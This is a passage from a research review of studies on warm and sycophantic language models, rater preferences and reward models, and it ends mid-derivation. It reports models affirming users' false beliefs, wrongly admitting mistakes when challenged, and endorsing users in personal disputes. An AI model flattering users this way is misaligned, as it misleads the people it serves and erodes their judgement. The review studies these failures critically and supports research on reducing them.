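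Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the distant ones, but not detectably more helpful (0.2 points). They liked moderate versions best. The difference in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth, because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grew to like the distant ones. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people will like this behaviour less over time than the short-term preferences companies usually train on would suggest. The relationship-seeking versions also joked, expressed emotions and talked about themselves, so the experiment covers much more than warmth.

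Stated preferences can also be misleading. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, asked 1,100 people in ten countries about a chatbot they had just used, and 76% said they would prefer a more human-like one. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but participants may have wanted a better conversation partner rather than a friendlier tone. When they explained what had made the chatbot seem human or not, they mostly mentioned the flow of the conversation, whether it understood their perspective, and its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth.

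In a second experiment with 2,400 people, participants wrote more to the most human-like chatbot but did not entrust it with more points in a trust game. Brazilians tended to respond well to human-like design, while Japanese participants were less willing to reuse a version with a human name and an informal style but no added warmth. These country differences are tentative because each version had only about 100 participants per country.

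Surface friendliness can backfire. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had an assistant argue against expert advice on a flood-barrier budget. Adding greetings, praise for the question and emojis made the assistant less persuasive but had no detectable effect on how many people followed its advice. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun (2025) found that compliments lowered trust when the assistant also changed its position to suit the user.

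### Five models trained to be warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer and counted their mistakes. They started with 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o rewrite each of ChatGPT's 3,667 responses in a warmer tone. They then used supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use raters' choices, to train Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o to imitate the rewritten responses.

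An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the instructions for the rewrites. GPT-4o had to keep every factual detail while sounding like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", reassuring the user and validating their feelings. Validation means affirming a user's claim, feeling, action or work. A model can affirm that someone feels sad without affirming what they believe, but it could learn to do both together.

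The researchers tested each model before and after training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test. After the warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The researchers also added sentences to the questions to see how the models dealt with feelings and false beliefs:

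| User's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Question with sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a false belief | 11.0 |
| Question with a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness made no clear difference, so sadness mattered more than emotion in general.

A false belief in the message, such as "I think the answer is London", made both kinds of model less accurate, but it affected the warm ones more. This is evidence of sycophancy, which means validating a user's mistake instead of correcting it. Sycophancy accounts for only about 4 points of the 11-point difference, because the warm models already made 6.8 points more errors when the message contained neither a false belief nor an emotion.

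Some answers lost factual content as well as their plain tone. In *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, a press release from their institute, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) give the example of a question about whether the moon landings were real. The original model answered yes and called the evidence overwhelming, while the warm model answered that there were "lots of differing opinions".

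The same press release also mixes up percentages and percentage points. The paper's abstract gives error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, which the press release turns into "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes" and "up to 30% less accurate". Suppose a model originally gets 10 answers in 100 wrong. Each description implies a different number of wrong answers after the warmth training:

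| Description | Wrong answers in 100 |
|---|---|
| Errors up 7.43 percentage points (paper's average) | about 17 |
| Errors up 60.3% (paper's average relative increase) | about 16 |
| Errors up 10 to 30 percentage points (abstract) | 20 to 40 |
| 10 to 30% more mistakes (press release) | 11 to 13 |
| Up to 30% less accurate (press release) | up to 37 |

The paper's average rise of 7.43 points is the best single summary. No test had an average rise as high as 10 points, so the range in the abstract presumably describes particular models and kinds of question. The paper also found that warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs, a relative increase consistent with a rise of 11 points from about 27%.

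### Whether the tone causes the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the examples, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth had caused the extra errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and maths, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

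The most important check was to train three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. Their error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13, and the cold models were consistently more accurate than the warm ones. If training on these conversations were enough to cause the errors, the cold models should have got worse too.

That comparison has some weaknesses. The instructions for the cold style also asked for concise, direct answers, which may have improved accuracy. For GPT-4o, the researchers used a lower learning rate for the cold version than for the warm one because cold training was unstable, and this changed the model more gently. A neutral version would have helped show how much of the difference came from warmth and how much from coldness.

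Shi and colleagues added one. They built a larger set of 15,870 ChatGPT conversations and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the original responses, and separately on warm rewrites. Averaging the three models' scores on the tests that both studies used gives:

| Test | Before training | Original responses | Warm rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 56.3% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
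| Common misconceptions | 76.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| Medical questions | 64.3% | 59.3% | 59.0% |

Training without added warmth reduced accuracy as much as training with it. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the long conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

This objection is serious but doesn't settle the matter. It can't easily explain why the cold models in the earlier study stayed accurate. It's possible that the original responses came from older versions of ChatGPT, while GPT-4o rewrote the warm ones. If rewriting improved the text in other ways, it could have hidden a harmful effect of warmth. Shi and colleagues also tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice questions, which give a model less room to soften its answer than free text does.

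The sycophancy test is even weaker evidence about the earlier result, because the three models resisted the user's view only 4% to 6% of the time before any training and could hardly get worse. A better experiment would have one model rewrite the same responses in warm, neutral and cold styles, train models on each version, and test them on open questions from users who are sad or mistaken.

Researchers can also test warmth by prompting models instead of fine-tuning them. When Ibrahim and colleagues told three of the original models to be warm, accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than with fine-tuning, though the loss reached 14 points for Qwen 32B when users stated false beliefs. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, the same kind of instruction cut GPT-4o-mini's general knowledge score from 73.2% to 62.0%. Part of that drop could come from the scoring, which required an exact match,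 so chatty answers might have lost marks. With the same prompt, Llama 8B's medical reasoning score halved but its maths score rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long, detailed prompt also encouraged it to reason. These results suggest that fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the losses, but a warm prompt also changes more than warmth.

### Where the link might come from

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why models trained to be warmer become less accurate. People often soften bad news or tell white lies to keep a relationship pleasant, so a model that learns from human text may learn that friendly people avoid contradicting others. Raters may also have preferred kind answers to correct ones in earlier training, in which case fine-tuning for warmth would strengthen a habit the model already had. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could give the same warmth training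 to models that have never been trained on raters' choices. If those models also became less accurate, raters' choices couldn't be the only cause.

The instructions for the rewrites are another possible source of error, because they asked for validation and reassurance as well as a friendly tone. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, a warm version of Mistral Small opened with an apology and "You're absolutely right". It then named John Swinney, who succeeded the man who resigned. Training on warm examples in which the assistant kindly tells people they are wrong might have had a different effect.

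Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, looked for the link between warmth and sycophancy inside Llama 2 7B, an older model. They found a direction for each trait by subtracting averages of the model's internal activity, as Fein and colleagues had done for hedging. If the angle between the two directions is θ, moving the model one step away from sycophancy also moves it cos θ steps away from warmth.

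Steering the model away from sycophancy cut its sycophancy score from 85.0 to 46.0, but also cut its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Steering towards warmth at the same time raised warmth only to 30.0 and left sycophancy at 51.5. When the researchers changed the coordinates so that a step along one direction left the other unchanged, warmth rose to 43.0 and sycophancy stayed at 51.5, so the two traits are partly separable in this model. Steering towards warmth alone didn't increase sycophancy, but sycophancy started at 85.0 and had little room to rise.

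The link between warmth and compliance with harmful requests varies between models. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured the overlap between the directions for the two traits. The overlap was high in Llama 3.1 8B but low in the Mistral and Qwen models even before fine-tuning, so a friendly tone doesn't have to come with such compliance.

### Attempts to keep both warmth and accuracy

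If the training data caused the loss of accuracy, better data should reduce it. Shi and colleagues assembled 4,803 examples that resembled their tests and had GPT-4o write warm answers to them. After training on these answers, accuracy fell by an average of 0.6 points across the same three tests and three models, compared with 5.9 points after training on the warm ChatGPT conversations.

However, this training also added less warmth. Training on the warm ChatGPT conversations had raised two models' scores by 0.81 and 0.94 points on a test of replies to people seeking counselling. Training on the new examples raised them by 0.14 and 0.09, and lowered the third model's score by 0.39. Warm training did better on other measures of empathy. All three models also became less honest, by 9 to 23 percentage points, on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as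 true.

A second version of the same data matched the tone to the task. GPT-4o wrote direct answers for maths, firm ones where the user might want agreement, professional ones for medicine and warm ones for emotional support. Models trained on this version were more honest under pressure than the uniformly warm ones in all three cases, by 7 to 29 points. They did worse on misconceptions and medical questions in most comparisons, so matching the tone didn't remove every drawback. This approach also assigns each question to one category, but someone worried about a diagnosis needs both accurate medical information and some kindness.

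Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward one small model directly for empathy. The model became more empathetic, but also worse at recalling facts and less honest under pressure. This was a single run, and the reward covered empathy, length and general quality but not factual correctness.

Stronger recent models still have trouble combining warmth with accuracy. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on conversations where the user needed correcting and others where the user deserved validation. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. Telling them to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but seven then failed more often to give deserved validation, and about half of the new failures were severe. In a smaller test, two of four assistants had this problem even when the prompt explicitly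 allowed warmth.

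## Agreement: when pleasing the user replaces correcting them

An assistant that never agreed with anyone would avoid sycophancy, but it would be wrong whenever the user was right. Researchers therefore have to judge which users were right before they can tell whether raters reward sycophancy. Much of the early work skipped this step, and including it changes the findings considerably.

### Where warranted agreement ends

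The same words can be sycophantic or not, depending on whether the facts or the situation call for correction. "Yes, that rent is too high" is a good reply to the owner of a coffee stall that takes in £1,200 a month. The same reply is sycophantic if the stall takes in £12,000 and the owner wants an excuse to stop paying.

The boundary is harder to find when an assistant changes its mind. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) responded to assistants' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions, although the challenge gave it no reason to. If the stall's owner had written that the landlord had cut the rent to £1,000, the assistant should have redone the sum. A harder case is "My friend runs a stall, and she says rents like this always work out," which is weak evidence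 about sales and has no bearing on the subtraction. One test of the assistant's response is whether it would have changed its answer as much if the friend had said that such stalls always fail.

Validating a feeling is usually harmless, because people generally know whether they are excited or hurt. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless counts excessive validation of feelings as one of three types of sycophancy, alongside validation of facts and of judgements. Feelings are harder to validate when they contain an accusation. Suppose the owner writes, "I'm furious that my sister won't lend me the money. She has never believed in me." An assistant that replies "That sounds painful" leaves open whether the sister is right to keep her savings, but one that replies "You have every right to feel betrayed" sides against her without having heard from her.

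Even disagreement can be sycophantic. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and an assistant that replies "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user but tells them what they may have hoped to hear. Silence about a problem is harder to classify. If the owner mentions the figures but asks only what colour to paint the stall, a helpful answer about paint contains nothing false but lets the plan go ahead. Cheng and colleagues found that replies meant to be neutral often came across as approval.

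A sycophantic answer can look identical to an ordinary mistake. Asking each question with and without the user's false belief, as Ibrahim and colleagues did in their warmth experiments, helps to tell them apart.

Moral questions seldom have an agreed answer, but responses to them can be compared in a similar way. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts, once from each person's side. Without special instructions, the model told both people they weren't at fault in 25% of the conflicts. When instructed to please the user, it did so in 63%. Sometimes neither person is at fault, so part of the 25% may be fair, but that can't explain the increase.

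### What raters choose when a reply agrees

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested in 2023. Even a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer ("but I'm really not sure") cut accuracy by up to 27%. They then examined whether the choices of Anthropic's paid workers could be a cause.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features. It then predicted which response the crowdworker had chosen from those features, using a kind of regression that Li and colleagues later applied to Arena votes. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. An advantage on any one feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs,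 biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem that raters like sycophancy. The figure for matching the user combines two features, agreement with what the user stated and with what they implied, which gives it an advantage over features counted only once. The label also covers preferences, not just beliefs. An assistant that gives a vegetarian a recipe without meat is matching the user's preferences, and raters should reward it for that.

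In a second test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that you must wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing, and sorted them by Claude 2's estimate of how likely each was to be true. For each one they prepared a correction without an explanation, a correction with one, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user.

The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time. The researchers had written the bare corrections by hand but had chosen each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts, using a related reward model to find the best. The comparison was therefore partly between a short reply and a long one already selected for its high score on a similar model. When the correction included an explanation, the agreeing reply usually scored lower, though for the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher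 45% of the time.

People also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access. None of them had written the message containing the misconception, so the comparison didn't test whether people like to hear that they are right. A worker who chose the false reply had either found it convincing or already believed the misconception, which is quite possible with popular ones.

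A weak judge matters more when it has many replies to choose from. Sharma and colleagues told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick one. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were sycophantic. A perfect judge would have reduced this to about 25%, so a truthful reply was available for about three-quarters of these misconceptions. In roughly two-thirds of those cases, the reward model picked a sycophantic reply instead. Averaged over all the misconceptions, picking replies with the reward model still reduced sycophancy, but only modestly.

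### Whether the user was right

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) revisits the same question by assessing the user's claim as well as the reply. The grader, usually Gemini 3 Flash Preview, labels each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported or contested, with separate labels for religious or value-based claims and for personal experiences that nobody else can verify. It then rates the reply from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation), with clarifying questions, neutral replies and omissions in between. A reply counts as inappropriate agreement only if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 275 of 299 examples.

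The team, who work at Meta, graded 41,783 instances from three preference datasets and compared the chosen replies with the rejected ones:

| Dataset | Chosen reply agreed more | Equal | Chosen reply agreed less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

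The gap is the share of pairs in which the chosen reply agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak. The 59% is still slightly higher than the 56% win rate LMSYS found for responses one standard deviation longer than their rivals, though only the LMSYS figure adjusts for which model wrote each response.

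Splitting the pairs by the user's claim is more revealing:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
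| Unsupported, about the user's own character | too few | too few | −7.7 |

Much of the preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right. This weakens the simplest explanation of sycophancy, that people like agreement, choose it whenever they can, and so train models to flatter them. Community Alignment's raters hardly favoured agreement. HH-RLHF's workers favoured it much less when a moral claim was invalid than when it was contested, so they seem to have noticed, at least sometimes, whether the claim deserved agreement.

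On Arena, however, voters favoured agreement most when the user's moral claim was invalid. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap of +23.4 points. Each group in the table had more than 100 pairs, and with 100 pairs chance could move a gap by around 13 points in either direction. Chance could explain Community Alignment's gap of −2.3 points, unless that group had a couple of thousand pairs, so it is safest to assume those raters had no clear preference. An AI model decided which moral claims were invalid, and voters may have disagreed with its decisions. Two other graders confirmed the direction of the overall gaps, but different models can make similar moral judgments.

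As the claims became more consequential, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points on Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 on HH-RLHF. The preference for agreement was generally stronger when users had shown little openness to contradiction.

Agreement with users who are right can also cause trouble later, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out. Suppose that 80 users in 100 are right, and that raters choose the agreeing reply 65% of the time for them but only 50% of the time for the other 20. The agreeing reply then wins 62% of the time overall. A reward model that can detect agreement but can't tell who is right will learn that average, and will favour agreement even with users who are wrong, although the raters had no such preference. To reduce this, the researchers suggest checking how a dataset's pairs are spread across valid and invalid claims, and reweighting them before training. (They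 also tested whether instructions for AI judges can increase sycophancy, which is a separate route.)

### People judging advice about themselves

Preference datasets mostly contain everyday requests. Cheng and colleagues studied users' quarrels with people they know, where users have much more reason to want agreement. They first compared 11 AI models with human advice, and report that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This appears to mean percentage points, since one of the human baselines is 0% and no rate can be 49% higher than zero. That baseline comes from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had voted that the writers of these posts did, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

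The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

| Rating (1 to 7) | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
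|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the assistant's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Would use it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Each figure is the estimated effect of endorsement compared with criticism. The first column covers the imagined experiment with 804 people, which also varied tone. Replies were either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, whether they endorsed or criticized. Tone alone had no detectable effect on any of these ratings. The only sign that it mattered was that endorsement raised trust in the assistant's integrity less when the tone was warm, and that result was barely statistically significant. Participants were evidently responding to the verdict, and a warm tone did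 little to make up for criticism.

Participants often called the assistant that agreed with them "objective", "fair" or "honest". Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that people know models flatter them but don't realise that the flattery is making them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Perhaps they recognise flattery as a general habit of chatbots but miss it when a chatbot agrees with them.

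The whole difference in these ratings could come from a dislike of criticism rather than a wish to hear that one is right, because the only alternative reply told people they were wrong. It is also unclear how much of the endorsement in the live conversations was undeserved. In an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous and fairly low-stakes conflicts, so in some of them the participant may well have been right.

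Cheng and Lee also worked on *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which added the missing neutral version. In one of its five studies, 500 people described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of three unlabelled assistants, all based on GPT-4o. One affirmed their views, one gave several perspectives without taking a side, and one challenged them. Asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the one that affirmed them, against 33.3% if they had picked at random. (The published test statistic implies that the other two got 25.0% and 20.4%, but not which got which.)

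People who picked the affirming assistant were more likely to say they did so because it understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging one to say it was easy to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. In a separate study of 391 people, the affirming assistant scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and for recognising people's strengths, and about the same for information. Many participants apparently preferred talking to the affirming assistant even though they could tell its advice was no better.

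All three assistants had the same instructions on tone, so a difference in intended friendliness can't explain the result. But a second call to the model removed any remaining "validating or affirming language" from the neutral assistant's responses, which is hard to do without also removing some kindness. The choice study shows a preference for affirmation, but some of that affirmation was probably deserved. The study had no equivalent of the Reddit verdicts, so nobody knows how many participants needed correcting.

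The preference doesn't seem to wear off quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues had people spend three weeks discussing questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, with one of the three assistants. People with the affirming assistant felt more understood than the neutral group from the start, and the gap widened over time. By the end, they were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). In the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people gradually tired of an assistant that sought a relationship with them. An assistant's agreement may keep its appeal longer than its attempts at friendship, though the two experiments measured different things.

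### Whether more agreement wins more approval

Naveed and Fain found no sign that a company would gain by making its model agree with users more. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement, the "soft-sycophantic" one to affirm users before gently raising any concerns, and the "hard-sycophantic" one to agree even when it had information to the contrary. Two hundred people each used one version to discuss three policy questions, including whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and rated it on five-point scales.

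| Version | Agrees with the user's stated view | Right after repeated pushback | Effect on respect rating | Effect on satisfaction rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Soft-sycophantic | not given here | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The first two columns of figures come from automated tests, with the agreement rates based on one survey of opinions about language technology. The last two show how much higher participants rated each version than the objective one. The objective version was by far the best at keeping to a correct answer, but participants rated it lowest. It also scored 0.52 points below the baseline for trust. However, neither sycophantic version was rated detectably higher than the baseline on any of these measures.

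One explanation is that the baseline was already agreeable enough. It sided with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, when 50% would be neutral. Its ratings were also high (4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction), leaving little room for improvement. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a gain of a quarter of a point, but the averages don't suggest that it did, since the baseline had the highest satisfaction and trust of the four versions.

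People may have marked the objective version down for reasons other than disagreement, because the instructions changed several other qualities too. The objective version had to skip "unnecessary praise and filler", prefer "brevity over padding", and admit when it wasn't certain, while the sycophantic versions had to be warm and sound confident. Raters in other studies have often marked down short, hedged or unfriendly replies that contained no disagreement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate agreement from the way the assistant expressed it. The participants also didn't knowingly choose wrong answers over right ones, since they never saw the factual questions used in the pushback test.

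In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. The emails improved by about the same amount in every group, so sycophantic feedback did no measurable harm. However, writing a complaint about the wrong headphones may be too easy a task to reveal any harm.

Other work suggests that approval levels off or falls as flattery becomes obvious. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies at five levels, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic". Trust and perceived competence didn't rise steadily with the level, and in most conditions people found openly sycophantic replies less warm. The exception was quarrels in personal relationships, where perceived warmth rose again at the most extreme level. Cheng and colleagues also found that people favoured endorsement in these situations.

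People may respond to different parts of sycophancy in opposite ways. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), trust in a chatbot had almost no correlation with how uncritically people thought the chatbot agreed with them. Trust was lower for chatbots that seemed obsequious (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34) and higher for those that seemed excited (0.24 and 0.25). A single sycophancy score would combine all three, so it could show almost no correlation with trust even if people reacted strongly to its parts.

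### Why the studies disagree

The experiments on personal conflicts found a clear liking for agreement, while the preference datasets show a small one that often depends on whether the user is right. These findings can all be correct, because the studies put people in quite different positions:

| Evidence | Whose belief is at stake | Difference between the replies | Question for the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
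| Misconception test (Sharma and colleagues) | A stranger's | Persuasive agreement or explained correction | Which do you prefer? |
| HH-RLHF | A paid worker's, in a conversation written for the job | Whatever two samples happened to contain | Which is more helpful and honest? |
| Chatbot Arena | The voter's own | Two models' ordinary replies | Which is better? |
| Personal conflicts (Cheng and colleagues) | The participant's own, or one they imagine | Endorsement or criticism | How good was it, and would you return? |
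| Choice of three (Ibrahim and colleagues) | The participant's own | Affirming, neutral or challenging | Which would you continue talking to? |
| Policy discussions (Naveed and Fain) | The participant's own | Agreement, tone, length and caution together | Did it respect you, and were you satisfied? |

A rater has no personal stake in a stranger's misconception, but someone who has just described a row with their sister has a reason to hope for one verdict and may have come to the assistant to get it. This could also explain the odd result that Arena's voters most favoured agreement on invalid moral claims, since they write prompts for their own purposes, while HH-RLHF's workers wrote theirs for pay. Community Alignment fits this explanation less well, because its raters were also discussing their own values. But they chose among four replies that one model had written to reflect different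 values, which may have encouraged them to look for the best answer rather than for support.

The replies differ much more in the experiments than in the preference data. In 40% to 70% of the preference pairs, both replies agreed with the user to the same degree, so we can't tell from the rater's choice how they feel about agreement. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, but two ordinary assistants may seldom differ that much if both have already learned to be agreeable. The small gaps in preference data are therefore a poor guide to how people would react to an assistant that firmly told them they were wrong.

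Raters' preferences also depend on the question they are asked. The words "helpful and honest" direct their attention to the content, while "continue talking to" invites a judgement about whether the assistant is good company. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants made this distinction when they chose the affirming assistant without claiming that its advice was the most useful. Preferences may also depend on whether a wrong answer has consequences. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), people answered factual questions with the help of either a sycophantic assistant or ordinary ChatGPT, and could check what it told them. Those given the sycophantic assistant trusted it less and were less willing to keep using it once they had a choice.

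No study has varied these conditions one at a time. Researchers could fairly easily ask people to describe a real dispute, show them replies that combine a warm or plain tone with endorsement, neutrality or criticism, and have strangers judge the same replies. If the people in the dispute favoured endorsement and the strangers didn't, the personal stake would be the likely cause. If both groups favoured it, the endorsing replies might just be better written. Researchers could also ask half of each group which reply is more helpful, and the other half which assistant they would rather talk to, to see how much the wording of the question affects their choices.

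## How small preferences become strong habits

Most of the preferences described so far are weak, but an assistant trained on them can pad its answers or flatter its users almost every time. One explanation is that training amplifies what raters like. The argument has four premises:

1. Raters slightly favour a quality, such as length or agreement.
2. The reward model learns to favour it too, sometimes more strongly than the raters did.
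3. Training then makes responses with that quality much more common.
4. The habit carries over to prompts where it does harm.

Raters' choices support the first premise for length. They also support it for agreement, but mainly when the user is right. The other premises are about models, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Reward models that exaggerate

A reward model that copied raters perfectly would favour each quality exactly as much as they do. To test whether real reward models do this, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the choices of four models with people's choices on their counterfactual pairs. The researchers had exaggerated five qualities in these pairs: length (the same points in more words), structure (such as lists instead of prose), jargon, vagueness (broad claims without detail) and sycophancy (validating the user and echoing their wording). The questions in the sycophancy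 pairs all expressed an opinion, for instance "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?"

| Exaggerated quality | How often reward models chose it | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

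The reward model fairly clearly favored responses with more of the five qualities (an average correlation of +0.36 with its choices), while people mildly disliked these exaggerations (−0.12).

The training data may explain why the reward models didn't learn people's dislike of jargon. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, a response with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time, perhaps because it was also better informed. Once rewriting had separated jargon from other qualities, people chose the version with more jargon only about one time in five. The reward models had learned from pairs in which jargon and knowledge often went together, and they chose that version 47.5% of the time. That rate is close to indifference, so the models hadn't learned to prefer jargon.

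A reward model's strong preference sometimes matches people's own. Structured responses won 65.5% of the relevant pairs in the training sample, while the reward models preferred them 89.5% of the time. But when structure was the main difference between two responses, people liked it just as much as the reward models did. The training collection also included data that AI models had helped to create, so not all the labels came from people. The labels that didn't may explain part of the mismatch.

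The human figures for sycophancy and length are unreliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one split as two-thirds. Three raters choosing at random between two responses would average 75% on this measure. The actual raters averaged 74.1% for sycophancy and 71.9% for length, but the comparison is rough because they could also call a tie. People's 50% for sycophancy may mean that they had no settled view of these pairs.

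Results from these reward models therefore don't support the second premise for sycophancy, but results from AI judges do. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. A company that replaced its human raters with such judges could push its assistant towards flattery more strongly than people would have.

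Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to repair the reward models by adding training pairs. For each quality, such as padding or jargon, they took pairs in which neither response had it, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to show it strongly, and kept that response labeled as rejected. After training on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each quality, plus some Arena examples in two cases, the average gap between the models' rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

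The repair worked best for vagueness and jargon, where the models' disagreement with the majority of people fell by about 23 and 17 points, respectively. For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, a change that chance could explain. The models already chose sycophantic replies slightly less often than people did, and the new pairs widened that gap. But a developer may not want to match people here if people choose the sycophantic reply half the time. Adding pairs that favor agreement when the user is right and disagreement when the user is wrong would probably be more useful.

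### What training does with a small gap

Even a reward model that copied raters perfectly could produce a strong habit. In RLHF, a response's reward is its score minus the drift penalty, β × log(new probability / starting probability). Suppose training has reached the best result possible under this rule. Every response to a prompt must then have the same score after the penalty, because otherwise the model could still gain by shifting probability from one response to another. Rearranging that condition gives

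new probability = starting probability × e^(score/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose that responses either have a quality or lack it, and are otherwise equally good. If raters choose the one with the quality a share w of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula turns this into

new odds = starting odds × [w / (1 − w)]^(1/β)

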